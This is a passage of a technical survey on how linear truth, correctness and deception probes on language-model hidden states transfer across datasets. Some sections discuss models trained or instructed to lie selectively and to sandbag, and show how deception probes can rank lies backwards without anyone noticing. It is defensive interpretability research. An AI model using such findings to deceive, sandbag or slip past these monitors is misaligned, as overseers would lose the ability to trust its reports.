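Take two features with unit variance within each class. The class means differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second. In the source, the features have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Then

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

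The probe can use the second feature to estimate the noise in the first. If the second feature is high, the first is probably high by chance too, so the probe subtracts 0.8 times the second from the first. This lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 per unit of weight on the first feature.

When the correlation in the target is −0.8, the subtraction adds noise, and the standard deviation rises to 1.71. The table gives the results for balanced classes, with the gain in bits over the constant predictor. The difference-of-means row uses the scale with the lowest log loss.

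| Probe | AUROC on source | AUROC on target | Gain on source | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression fitted on source | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression refitted on target | 0.66 | 0.88 | −1.03 | 0.38 |

The target distribution has as much usable information as the source distribution, so the entire 1.4-bit drop in the probe's gain is mismatch loss. Recalibrating the frozen probe would raise its gain to only 0.06 bits, because its direction is wrong for the target.

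Someone who compared the source and the target one feature at a time would miss this shift, because each feature keeps the same mean and variance in each class.

The reversal is an extreme case. If the target correlation is $r$, the frozen logistic regression has noise variance $1.64 - 1.6r$, compared with 1 for the difference of means. It therefore ranks better whenever $r$ is above 0.4, half the source value. If the correlation disappears, its AUROC is 0.71, only slightly below the 0.76 of the difference of means.

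### Choosing between the two directions

Logistic regression has the advantage on data like the source because it minimises the log loss directly. It is also the right choice for estimating usable information, which depends on the best probe in the family. Marks and Tegmark similarly include the covariance correction in their experiments only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data.

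The difference of means has another advantage when examples are scarce. It needs only two averages, whereas $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ also requires the covariance of every pair of entries. With fewer examples than entries, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse.

But the difference of means is sensitive to scale. Suppose one feature has a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature has a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10. The difference-of-means probe gives the second feature twice the weight of the first and has an AUROC of 0.57. Logistic regression almost ignores the second feature and reaches 0.76. Standardising each feature first would fix this example, but it would not account for correlations between features.

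The difference of means also doesn't protect against a feature that predicts the label only in the source. In the earlier example with a core feature and an unstable one, both methods give the unstable feature the larger weight. They therefore rank the four possible cases in the same order, and the AUROC of both falls from 0.98 to 0.65. The difference of means drops features that only cancel noise, but it keeps any feature whose mean differs between the classes in the fitting data.

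In practice, the two methods are often closer than the formulas suggest, because researchers usually fit logistic regression with an L2 penalty. For the Gaussian classes above, the penalised probe's direction is

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ is zero without a penalty and very large under a strong one. As $\kappa$ grows, $\Sigma$ matters less and the direction approaches $\delta$. With $\kappa = 1$, the probe in the two-feature example has an AUROC of 0.84 on the source and 0.70 on the target, between the two extremes. So the penalty that does best on source validation data also determines how heavily the probe relies on the source's correlations.

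Published comparisons roughly fit this account. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, made by combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The probe that transferred best used the plain difference of means. Adding the covariance correction improved results on data like the training data but worsened them on other datasets. A commenter on the post who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* reports the same pattern. However, each probe in the post was fitted on only 400 questions, while the hidden state has 5,120 entries, so poor covariance estimates may also have worsened the corrected probes' results. Logistic regression did about as well as most of the other methods.

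*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) fitted difference-of-means and logistic regression probes to judge whether medical answers written in textbook prose were correct. The two kinds of probe performed equally well.

Logistic regression sometimes transfers better than the difference of means. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes on synthetic high-stakes and low-stakes messages and tested them on real conversations. With scores averaged over all tokens, logistic regression reached 0.774 and the difference of means 0.737. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe on the last token did best on the unfamiliar data, at 0.879. These gaps are small compared with the differences between datasets, so the fitting method probably matters much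 less than the fitting data. With enough labelled examples from the target distribution, refitting a logistic regression is better than using either frozen probe.

### Components that transfer and components that don't

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, and we don't know in advance which combinations of them will keep their relation to the label on a different dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such combinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their source dataset contains role-playing scenarios in which the model answers honestly or deceptively. The three target datasets are Confirm and Report, which are both about concealed insider trading, and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

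Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer-15 hidden states over each response and computed the principal components of the source data, which are perpendicular directions ranked from most to least variation in the hidden states. They kept the top 100 out of a possible 4,096.

A logistic regression fitted on the full source hidden states had an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes fitted on the targets, using only the 100 source components, reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The hidden states therefore contained information that the source probe did not use, and much of it was in directions along which the source data also varied.

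Yoo and Skapars then asked whether a probe could still learn its weights from the source if it used only some of the 100 components. They started with an empty set and added one component per round. In each round, they tried every remaining component, fitting a probe on the source each time, and kept the one that gave the highest AUROC on the target. They stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, the search chose 8 components for Confirm, 15 for Report and 14 for sandbagging.

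Probes restricted to these components scored 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes fitted on those targets. Yoo and Skapars searched for the components using four fifths of the target data and scored the probes on the rest, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the scores. But the search required target labels, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on what selecting components can achieve.

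Selecting components can remove a feature but can't reverse the sign of its weight. In the two-feature example, dropping the second feature raises the target AUROC from 0.66 to 0.76, but reaching 0.88 requires a positive weight on that feature, and fitting on the source data gives it a negative one. In the experiments, however, selection alone nearly matched the target-fitted probes, so most of the source probe's shortfall on the target data seems to have come from components that could be dropped.

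Simpler rules did not find the right components. Choosing those with the most variance worked only on Confirm, where transfer was already good. Choosing those with the largest weights in the source probe did no better than using the full hidden state. Even ranking them by their weights in a *target*-fitted probe gave uneven results, and on sandbagging the resulting probe scored below chance. A likely reason is that some components separate the classes well in both datasets but in opposite directions, so the weights learned from the source have the wrong sign for the target. A useful component has to separate the target classes, and do so in the same direction as in the source.

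Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, they showed a language model the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. No component got more than 6. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

A source-fitted probe on those 19 components reached 0.881 on Report, closing 78 percent of the gap between the full source probe and the greedy search. On sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25 percent. Five components appeared in the greedy selections for more than one target, and the judge gave three of them its top rating, compared with about one expected by chance. This is suggestive but based on very few components. The study also uses only one model, one layer and one source dataset, so it weakly supports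 its broader suggestion that how well probes transfer depends largely on choosing the right subspace.

### Two labels that coincide in the fitting data

Sometimes no choice of method or components can help, because the fitting data don't distinguish the intended label from another label. Dylan Jayabahu studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which the system prompt tells a language model a secret bit, for example by saying that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial.

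Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer. In ally trials, the two are always equal. A probe fitted on ally trials to predict the true bit is therefore the same as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer, because both get the same hidden states and labels. Adding more ally trials would not make the two probes differ.

With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels of a binary task turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. On rival trials, therefore,

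$$\text{AUROC for truth} + \text{AUROC for prescribed answer} = 1.$$

This follows from the labels alone, provided there are only two possible answers. With more than two, knowing that an answer is false would not determine which one is true.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train some models to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, and prompted others to do the same. The table compares probes fitted only on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials. The label is always the true bit. The scores are final-layer AUROCs for predicting the true bit on held-out rival trials.

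| Model | Lies to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

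The first row averages three training runs. The last two models did not learn the game properly. They gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time.

The probe fitted on ally trials behaves like a detector of the prescribed answer in the first four rows and more like a truth detector in the last two. The label argument shows only that we can't tell from the ally trials which way the probe will behave.

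A small model shows what might decide it. Let the true bit $t$ and the prescribed answer $a$ each be 1 or −1, and let

$$h = t\,v + a\,u + \text{noise},$$

where $v$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. On ally trials $a = t$, so the class means differ by $2(u+v)$, and both logistic regression and the difference of means find the direction $u + v$. On rival trials $a = -t$, and the average score along that direction is

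$$(u+v)\cdot(t\,v - t\,u) = t\,\big(\lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2\big).$$

The probe therefore ranks rival trials correctly if the true bit shifts the hidden state more than the prescribed answer does, and in reverse order if it shifts the hidden state less. In the models that lied reliably, probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and in reverse only at later ones. This would make sense if the upcoming answer has a larger effect on the hidden state than the true bit does near the output.

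The same model explains why mixed fitting works. In an equal mixture of ally and rival trials, the prescribed answer is independent of the truth, so its contribution averages out of both class means and the fitted direction is $v$ alone. The angle between the two fitted directions gives a rough check, though real hidden states are more complicated than two directions plus noise. The model predicts a reversal when the cosine between $u+v$ and $v$ is below 0.71, and Jayabahu measured cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models.

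Truth is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or. So the probe fitted on mixed data can't be getting the truth from those two, even if the hidden state contains both. The hidden state must contain something else that makes the true bit linearly readable.

Mixed fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Extra ally trials could not have separated the labels, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating them rather than from the additional data. Mixed fitting also needs rival trials with known true answers, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may not have.

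A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt that the network has carried forward, not detecting what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore built a version where the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The probe can therefore read an inferred bit too. But three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 comes only from stated bits.

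Marks and Tegmark had earlier used a similar remedy on true and false statements. A statement that a city is in a country tends to be true when the two names are closely associated. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false even though the names are closely associated. Adding negated statements like this to the fitting data weakens the correlation between truth and association. Probes fitted on the expanded data generalised better, though mostly to other negated statements.

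### Labels that mostly coincide

Two labels don't have to agree perfectly to cause trouble. Some researchers build deception probes from pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to deceive. The label records which instruction the model received, while the researcher wants to detect lies. Let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If the instructions are equally common, and the deceptive one always calls for a lie, the labels agree on a share

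$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

of the examples. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5 percent of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions perfectly under one wording, which made the labels identical. An obedient model produces clean-looking data from which nobody can tell whether a probe detects lies or instructions to lie.

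A researcher can tell which label a probe follows from the trials where the labels disagree, but these may be rare. A dataset needs 500 trials to contain 25 disagreements on average if the labels agree 95 percent of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99 percent. The researcher can measure the two lying rates without a probe, and so check in advance whether the dataset is large enough.

### Why refitting can mislead

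The same ambiguity can make refitted probes unstable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded directives about what to tell rivals, without changing its weights. He fitted a probe on one wording and froze it. For each of the other 14 wordings, he compared this frozen probe with one refitted on that wording's ally trials.

The frozen probe's AUROCs on rival trials ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the refitted probes' range could suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. The two probes mentioned earlier, which scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, are the most extreme pair, and both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The usual check on held-out data can't detect the problem, because the labels coincide in the held-out ally trials too.

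Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals 80.3 and 80.5 percent of the time, yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among 12 pairs of wordings with similar lying rates, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. In the 10 of those pairs where both wordings had a frozen-probe score, the frozen AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025. In the two-direction model, this instability would arise if $u$ and $v$ had similar lengths, because a small change in either can then reverse the ranking.

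These results don't show that freezing a probe is generally safer than refitting it. The frozen probe was also fitted on ally trials, so its fitting data could not separate truth from the prescribed answer. Its direction happened to rank rival trials correctly, but Jayabahu did not test whether a different reference wording would have worked as well. The accounting identity requires a probe refitted on rival trials. When researchers can refit only on ally trials, reporting both the frozen and refitted probes at least shows whether an apparent change in the model depends on the fit.

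### What a below-chance score means

When a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.006 on a deceptive model, the hidden states still separate rival trials by their true bit almost perfectly, but the probe ranks them backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994. If the information were missing, the AUROC would be near 0.5, so a score far below 0.5 is not evidence that the model has hidden or erased the truth.

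Reversing a probe with such a score doesn't make it a truth detector, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies, and knowing when to reverse it requires knowing which users are rivals. The score also doesn't identify the feature the probe follows. The probe could be following the prescribed answer, the answer the model is about to give, or something else that agreed with the truth in the fitting data but disagrees with it in the test data.

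A probe fitted to detect one property can appear to detect another when the two are correlated in the test data. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, then used them to classify statements as true or false. The probes did well on some datasets where true statements were more probable, and worse than chance on some where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

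An AUROC slightly above or below 0.5 may be noise. Jayabahu's rival test sets had about 150 trials, and with balanced labels and no real signal, an AUROC from 150 trials has a standard error of about 0.05. Changing the random seed can shift the score by more than that. For an instructed Qwen2.5-7B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 across three seeds, so a report based on the first seed alone would have described a strong reversal.

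Jayabahu doesn't claim that coinciding labels caused the below-chance scores that other researchers have reported for deception probes. Some of those models may have changed how they represent the truth. Showing that a concept is no longer linearly readable would require a probe that does no better than chance even when fitted on plenty of labelled examples from the deceptive setting. The probes fitted on mixed data to read the inferred bit gave that result through layer 16, before the network had made the bit linearly readable.

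## How truth and correctness probes transfer between datasets

Since 2023, researchers have fitted truth probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to others, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, probes fitted on comparisons between numbers could judge whether translations were correct, while in another, a classifier failed on statements containing the word "not". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the test data resembled the training data and in which baselines the researchers used.

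### New topics and negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. SAPLMA is a small neural network, not a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell applied it to OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, which both have 32 layers, and tried five layers from the 16th to the last. They trained on five of the six topics in their dataset and tested on the sixth, which checks transfer to a new topic within the same dataset.

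Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retested this approach along with a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The Burns method looks for a direction that separates the two statements in each pair with opposite truth values. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They tested LLaMA-30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark cite statements containing "not" as an example of these failures. A classifier fitted only on affirmative statements may be following close association instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

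Marks and Tegmark built their datasets partly to answer this criticism. They fitted probes on statements about cities or on comparisons between numbers, with and without the opposite statements. They tested the probes on translations, negations, statements joined by "and" or "or", and three less tidy datasets from earlier work. They used logistic regression, the difference of means and the Burns method on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

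In the two larger models, all three kinds of probe fitted on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95 percent of Spanish–English translations correctly. Garg's text baseline was at chance on this transfer.

Transfer generally improved with model size, and differences in the hidden states may explain why. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe following one direction would rank the other dataset backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both datasets separated along a common direction. Whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends on the model and the layer. Across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations separated first along opposite directions, then along roughly perpendicular ones, and finally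 along similar ones.

The negated statements also help to separate truth from plausibility, which is why the probes fitted to detect likely text did worse than chance on some datasets. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. For translations, the correlation was 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

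These experiments test the probe's direction more than its threshold. Marks and Tegmark centred the hidden states and used probes without a bias term. If a new dataset shifts every hidden state by the same amount, centring removes the shift, but the shift would affect a deployed probe with a fixed threshold. Their own statements were also deliberately simple and unambiguous.

Later work falls on both sides of this debate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that transfer depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. It tests this by fitting four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and applying them to negated versions of the same facts, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This proposal fits the effect of model size that Marks and Tegmark found. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retrained SAPLMA,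 chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, and tested that layer's classifier on altered versions. Mishra and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that truth probes rely on superficial resemblance to their training data and fail after small changes such as paraphrasing.

### Recovered accuracy across 18 datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?* made a much broader comparison in 2024, testing each of roughly 1,500 probes on 18 datasets. The datasets include factual statements, exam questions, and questions about the sentiment of a review or the subject of a news article. A "true" example is often one in which the model has seen the right option for a question.

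The post's measure is recovered accuracy, the frozen probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the best probe fitted on the target, capped at 100 percent. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36 percent had a recovered accuracy above 80 percent. The best probe, trained at layer 21 on a dataset about sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, averaged 92.8 percent.

This ratio makes weak transfer look better than it is, because it includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels. If the best refitted probe is 95 percent accurate, a probe that recovers 80 percent of that accuracy is 76 percent accurate, which is 58 percent of the best probe's improvement over guessing. If the best refitted probe is only 65 percent accurate, a probe that recovers 80 percent is 52 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. Two commenters on the post asked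 about the actual accuracies for a similar reason, and the author replied that the reference accuracies seemed sensible.

When the post groups the datasets by how well probes transfer between them, the groups match the three earlier papers that the datasets came from. Each paper used its own style of prompt. In one, for instance, every prompt ended with a question about the probability of the answer being plausible. Probes may therefore learn something tied to the prompt, although the three collections also differ in subject and difficulty.

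The post also tests the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It finds that 94.6 percent of the probes with good transfer measured more than how likely a statement was, but many of them did worse than prompting the model for an answer.

### Five degrees of shift

In ProbeDrift, the largest recent test, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, not whether a given statement is true. The label is usually AlignScore, a smaller language model's score for how well the answer agrees with a reference answer.

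The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. To compute it, the experimenter discards the answers one by one, starting with the one the probe considers least reliable, and plots the average correctness of the answers that remain. If $A$ is the area under this curve, then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where the oracle always discards the worst remaining answer. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

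Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and the probe discards them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The average correctness of the remaining answers starts at 1/2 and then becomes 2/3, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. The oracle gets 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792, and random discarding stays at 0.5. The PRR is therefore 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the probe's scores.

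ProbeDrift keeps the test data fixed and changes the fitting data, which always contains 1,800 examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) whose answers are about two words long. The probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and it needs no fitting.

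| Fitting data | SAPLMA, middle layer | SAPLMA, last layer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One medical question dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe beats the model's own sequence probability only when it is fitted on data from the test dataset. On Gemma-2-9B it scores lower even then, at 0.58 against 0.64, and it scores between 0.11 and 0.35 after a distribution shift.

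The decline is uneven. A probe fitted on three summarisation datasets did slightly better on question answering than one fitted on a single dataset of medical questions. Variety in the fitting data may matter as much as having the right task, but the difference could also be noise. On a smaller set of tests, scores after a change of task had a standard deviation of 0.05 across random seeds, even when averaged over three datasets.

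Every row uses the same test data, so the first row is the refitted probe and the others are frozen probes applied to the same target. The whole drop in PRR from 0.63 to 0.26 is therefore a form of mismatch, not missing information. Recalibration wouldn't raise the PRR.

Stacey and colleagues used linear predictors to confirm that the information remained. They fitted regressions that compress the hidden state to two numbers, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual correctness. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.54 after fitting on TriviaQA, 0.26 after fitting on the nine other datasets, and 0.27 after fitting on summarisation. On PubMedQA, which has longer answers, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09.

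### Choices whose effects appear after a shift

Several choices that hardly affect a probe's score in distribution have large effects on other data, and the choice of layer is one of them. Averaged over six language models, SAPLMA scored 0.59 in distribution at the middle layer and 0.55 at the last layer. When the task changed, these scores fell to 0.20 and 0.05. Someone choosing a layer by its in-distribution score would therefore have little reason to avoid the last one. The pattern held for five of the six models, but Qwen-2.5-3B did better at later layers.

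Pooling had a similar effect, with the largest difference when the task changed. In distribution, averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens scored 0.59 and using only the last token scored 0.57. Both scored 0.27 with the nine mixed datasets as the source, but after a change of task, averaging scored 0.20 and using only the last token scored 0.08.

For linear probes, the training procedure mattered most. On a reduced set of tests, linear regression trained by gradient descent scored 0.52 in distribution and 0.26 after a change of task, compared with 0.58 and 0.25 for SAPLMA. The exact least-squares solution scored only 0.39 and 0.05. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 entries and there were 1,800 examples, so the exact solution could fit the noise in the training labels. Gradient descent probably avoided some of this by stopping before it reached that solution. These results suggest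 that the poor transfer in ProbeDrift isn't specific to nonlinear probes, and that a badly fitted linear probe can make it much worse.

Training on four times as many examples from the source raised SAPLMA's score on Llama after a change of task only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. Stacey and colleagues also tested probes that Obeso and colleagues had trained on 10,000 examples with more detailed labels. Those probes scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones.

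The choice of training label had a small effect on results for short answers and a large effect on results for long answers. The table shows results for the middle-layer probe on PubMedQA, with either AlignScore or GPT-5's judgment as the label.

| Label used for fitting | Label used for testing | In distribution | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
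| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Probes for long answers seem hardly to transfer when the labels come from AlignScore alone. They transfer much better when the labels come from GPT-5's judgments, so part of the apparent failure comes from the label. On PubMedQA, AlignScore gives low scores to answers that say only "yes" or "no", so the label partly depends on whether the model elaborated. In a small check against one human reader's preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement, AlignScore scored 0.84 on SciQ and GPT-5 scored 0.80. On XSum summaries, AlignScore scored 0.32 and GPT-5 scored 0.52.

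Stacey and colleagues propose relying less on the probe for less familiar examples. They measure how far each new example's hidden state is from the fitting data, adjusting for how much the fitting data vary in each direction. For the closest examples, they weight the probe's ranking and the sequence-probability ranking equally. The probe's weight falls with distance and reaches zero for examples farther away than the median fitting example.

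On Llama's short answers, this back-off rule scored 0.66 in distribution, 0.61 with the nine mixed datasets, and 0.57 in the three harder settings. Sequence probability alone also scored 0.57 in those harder settings, so after a large shift the rule works by using it in place of the probe. The rule has an advantage over refitting because it needs no target labels, but it depends on a good fallback. On long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance, the rule lowered the in-distribution score from 0.32 to 0.20.

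### Changing style, specialty or exam

ProbeDrift's settings change the subject, the prompt and the answer length together. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these changes using medical exam questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, and paired each with its correct answer and with one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet writing.

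They fitted a logistic regression probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100. Its input was the hidden state at the end of a prompt asking whether the answer was medically correct. The mean AUROC on textbook prose was 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much it fell under each change.

| Change | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
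| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style, best layer chosen for each style | 0.10 |
| New writing style, layer chosen on textbook prose only | 0.16 |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues emphasise the second row and conclude that the probe is largely robust to style, with a fall about half as large as the fall on MedMCQA. But choosing the best layer for each style requires labelled data in that style. The third row is the fairer comparison, because the tests on other exams used the layer chosen on textbook prose. In that row, a new writing style lowers performance more than moving to MMLU-medical does.

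Clinical notes were the hardest style. Fitting the probe on all four styles, rather than on textbook prose alone, raised its score on the other three by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.033. On 84 questions the public had posted online, the textbook probe scored 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones. The probes also tended to classify correct sentences as incorrect when they contained explicit negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still applies to some probes.

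The form of the questions is not the main reason for the fall on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of them in MedQA's style, without changing the answers, barely changed the probe's score (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original questions). When the generator rewrote the answers too, the same frozen probe scored 0.727. A probe fitted on such rewritten items scored 0.766 on 20 held-out questions, so little mismatch remained.

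Mishra and colleagues infer by elimination that the problem is how MedMCQA's items are written, most plausibly the wrong answers. This is reasonable, but they would need to refit the probe on the original items to show whether the frozen probe has the wrong direction or the hidden states contain less linear information about those answers. The same AI system also rewrote the wrong answers and wrote the probe's fitting data, so the probe may detect stylistic traces that the system leaves in wrong answers. A text-only baseline would help rule this out.

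The probes were also poorly calibrated. Across models and writing styles, their predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average. Fitting a simple correction reduced this gap to 0.135. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so transferred information could be negative despite the fair AUROC.

### Comparing the probe's answer with the model's

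*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a study of mistakes about information in the prompt. Each prompt contained assignments of eight tasks to eight named entities, a block of distracting text, and a question about which task belonged to one of the entities. The assignments were random, so the model couldn't answer from general knowledge. A linear softmax probe predicted the correct task from the hidden state at the end of the question.

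The probe supplied its own answer instead of predicting directly whether the model was right. Each trial's score was the probe's confidence, made negative if its answer differed from the model's. The model's own confidence was measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring options. Across 16 models, the probe-based score had an AUROC for separating correct trials from mistakes that was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence. The probe's confidence alone improved on the model's by only 0.003. The probe can be confident about the correct answer while the model gives a different one, so a confident probe doesn't mean that the model is right.

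Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. The score kept its advantage over model confidence in every model under each single change. The mean advantage was 0.120 before any change and 0.100 under single changes, with a 95 percent interval from 0.065 to 0.136. When they combined two changes, the mean advantage fell to about 0.07, and the advantage for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, became negative.

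These figures measure the frozen probe's advantage over another score, not its accuracy, so the advantage could persist even if both scores became worse. The paper also doesn't explain how the vocabulary test works, even though a probe with one output for each task word has no output for words absent from its fitting data. The entropy of the model's output probabilities is a stronger alternative than model confidence. In the 16-model comparison, the probe's advantage over entropy was 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

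### Why the results conflict

The size of the shift accounts for a large part of the disagreement. ProbeDrift includes the method HUQ-SATMD, which combines sequence probability with a measure of how unusual the hidden states are. On Llama's short answers, it scored 0.58 in distribution and 0.59 when fitted on the nine mixed datasets, so a paper that tested only that shift could reasonably call it robust. But it scored −0.14 when fitted on the medical question dataset. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that 54 percent of the papers tested only one kind of shift, and no two used the same combination of target datasets.

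Different datasets can also share wording and format. When the target is SciQ, the nine mixed datasets still include TriviaQA and CoQA, which have similarly short answers. In the binding experiments, the new prompts contain new words or distractions, but the model still has to match an entity with a task. Success under these conditions shows that a probe can tolerate some variation, but not how well it will do on a different task.

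Whether a probe appears to transfer well can depend on the baseline. With mixed fitting data, SAPLMA scores 0.46, which is 73 percent of its in-distribution score but well below the 0.57 that sequence probability achieves without any fitting. In the medical study, the probe had a higher AUROC than the model's probability of answering "yes" for the two smaller models, but was level with it or within 0.01 for the two larger ones. The "yes" probability was also less affected by writing style. Stacey and colleagues report that 46 percent of the papers they surveyed lacked a strong baseline of this kind.

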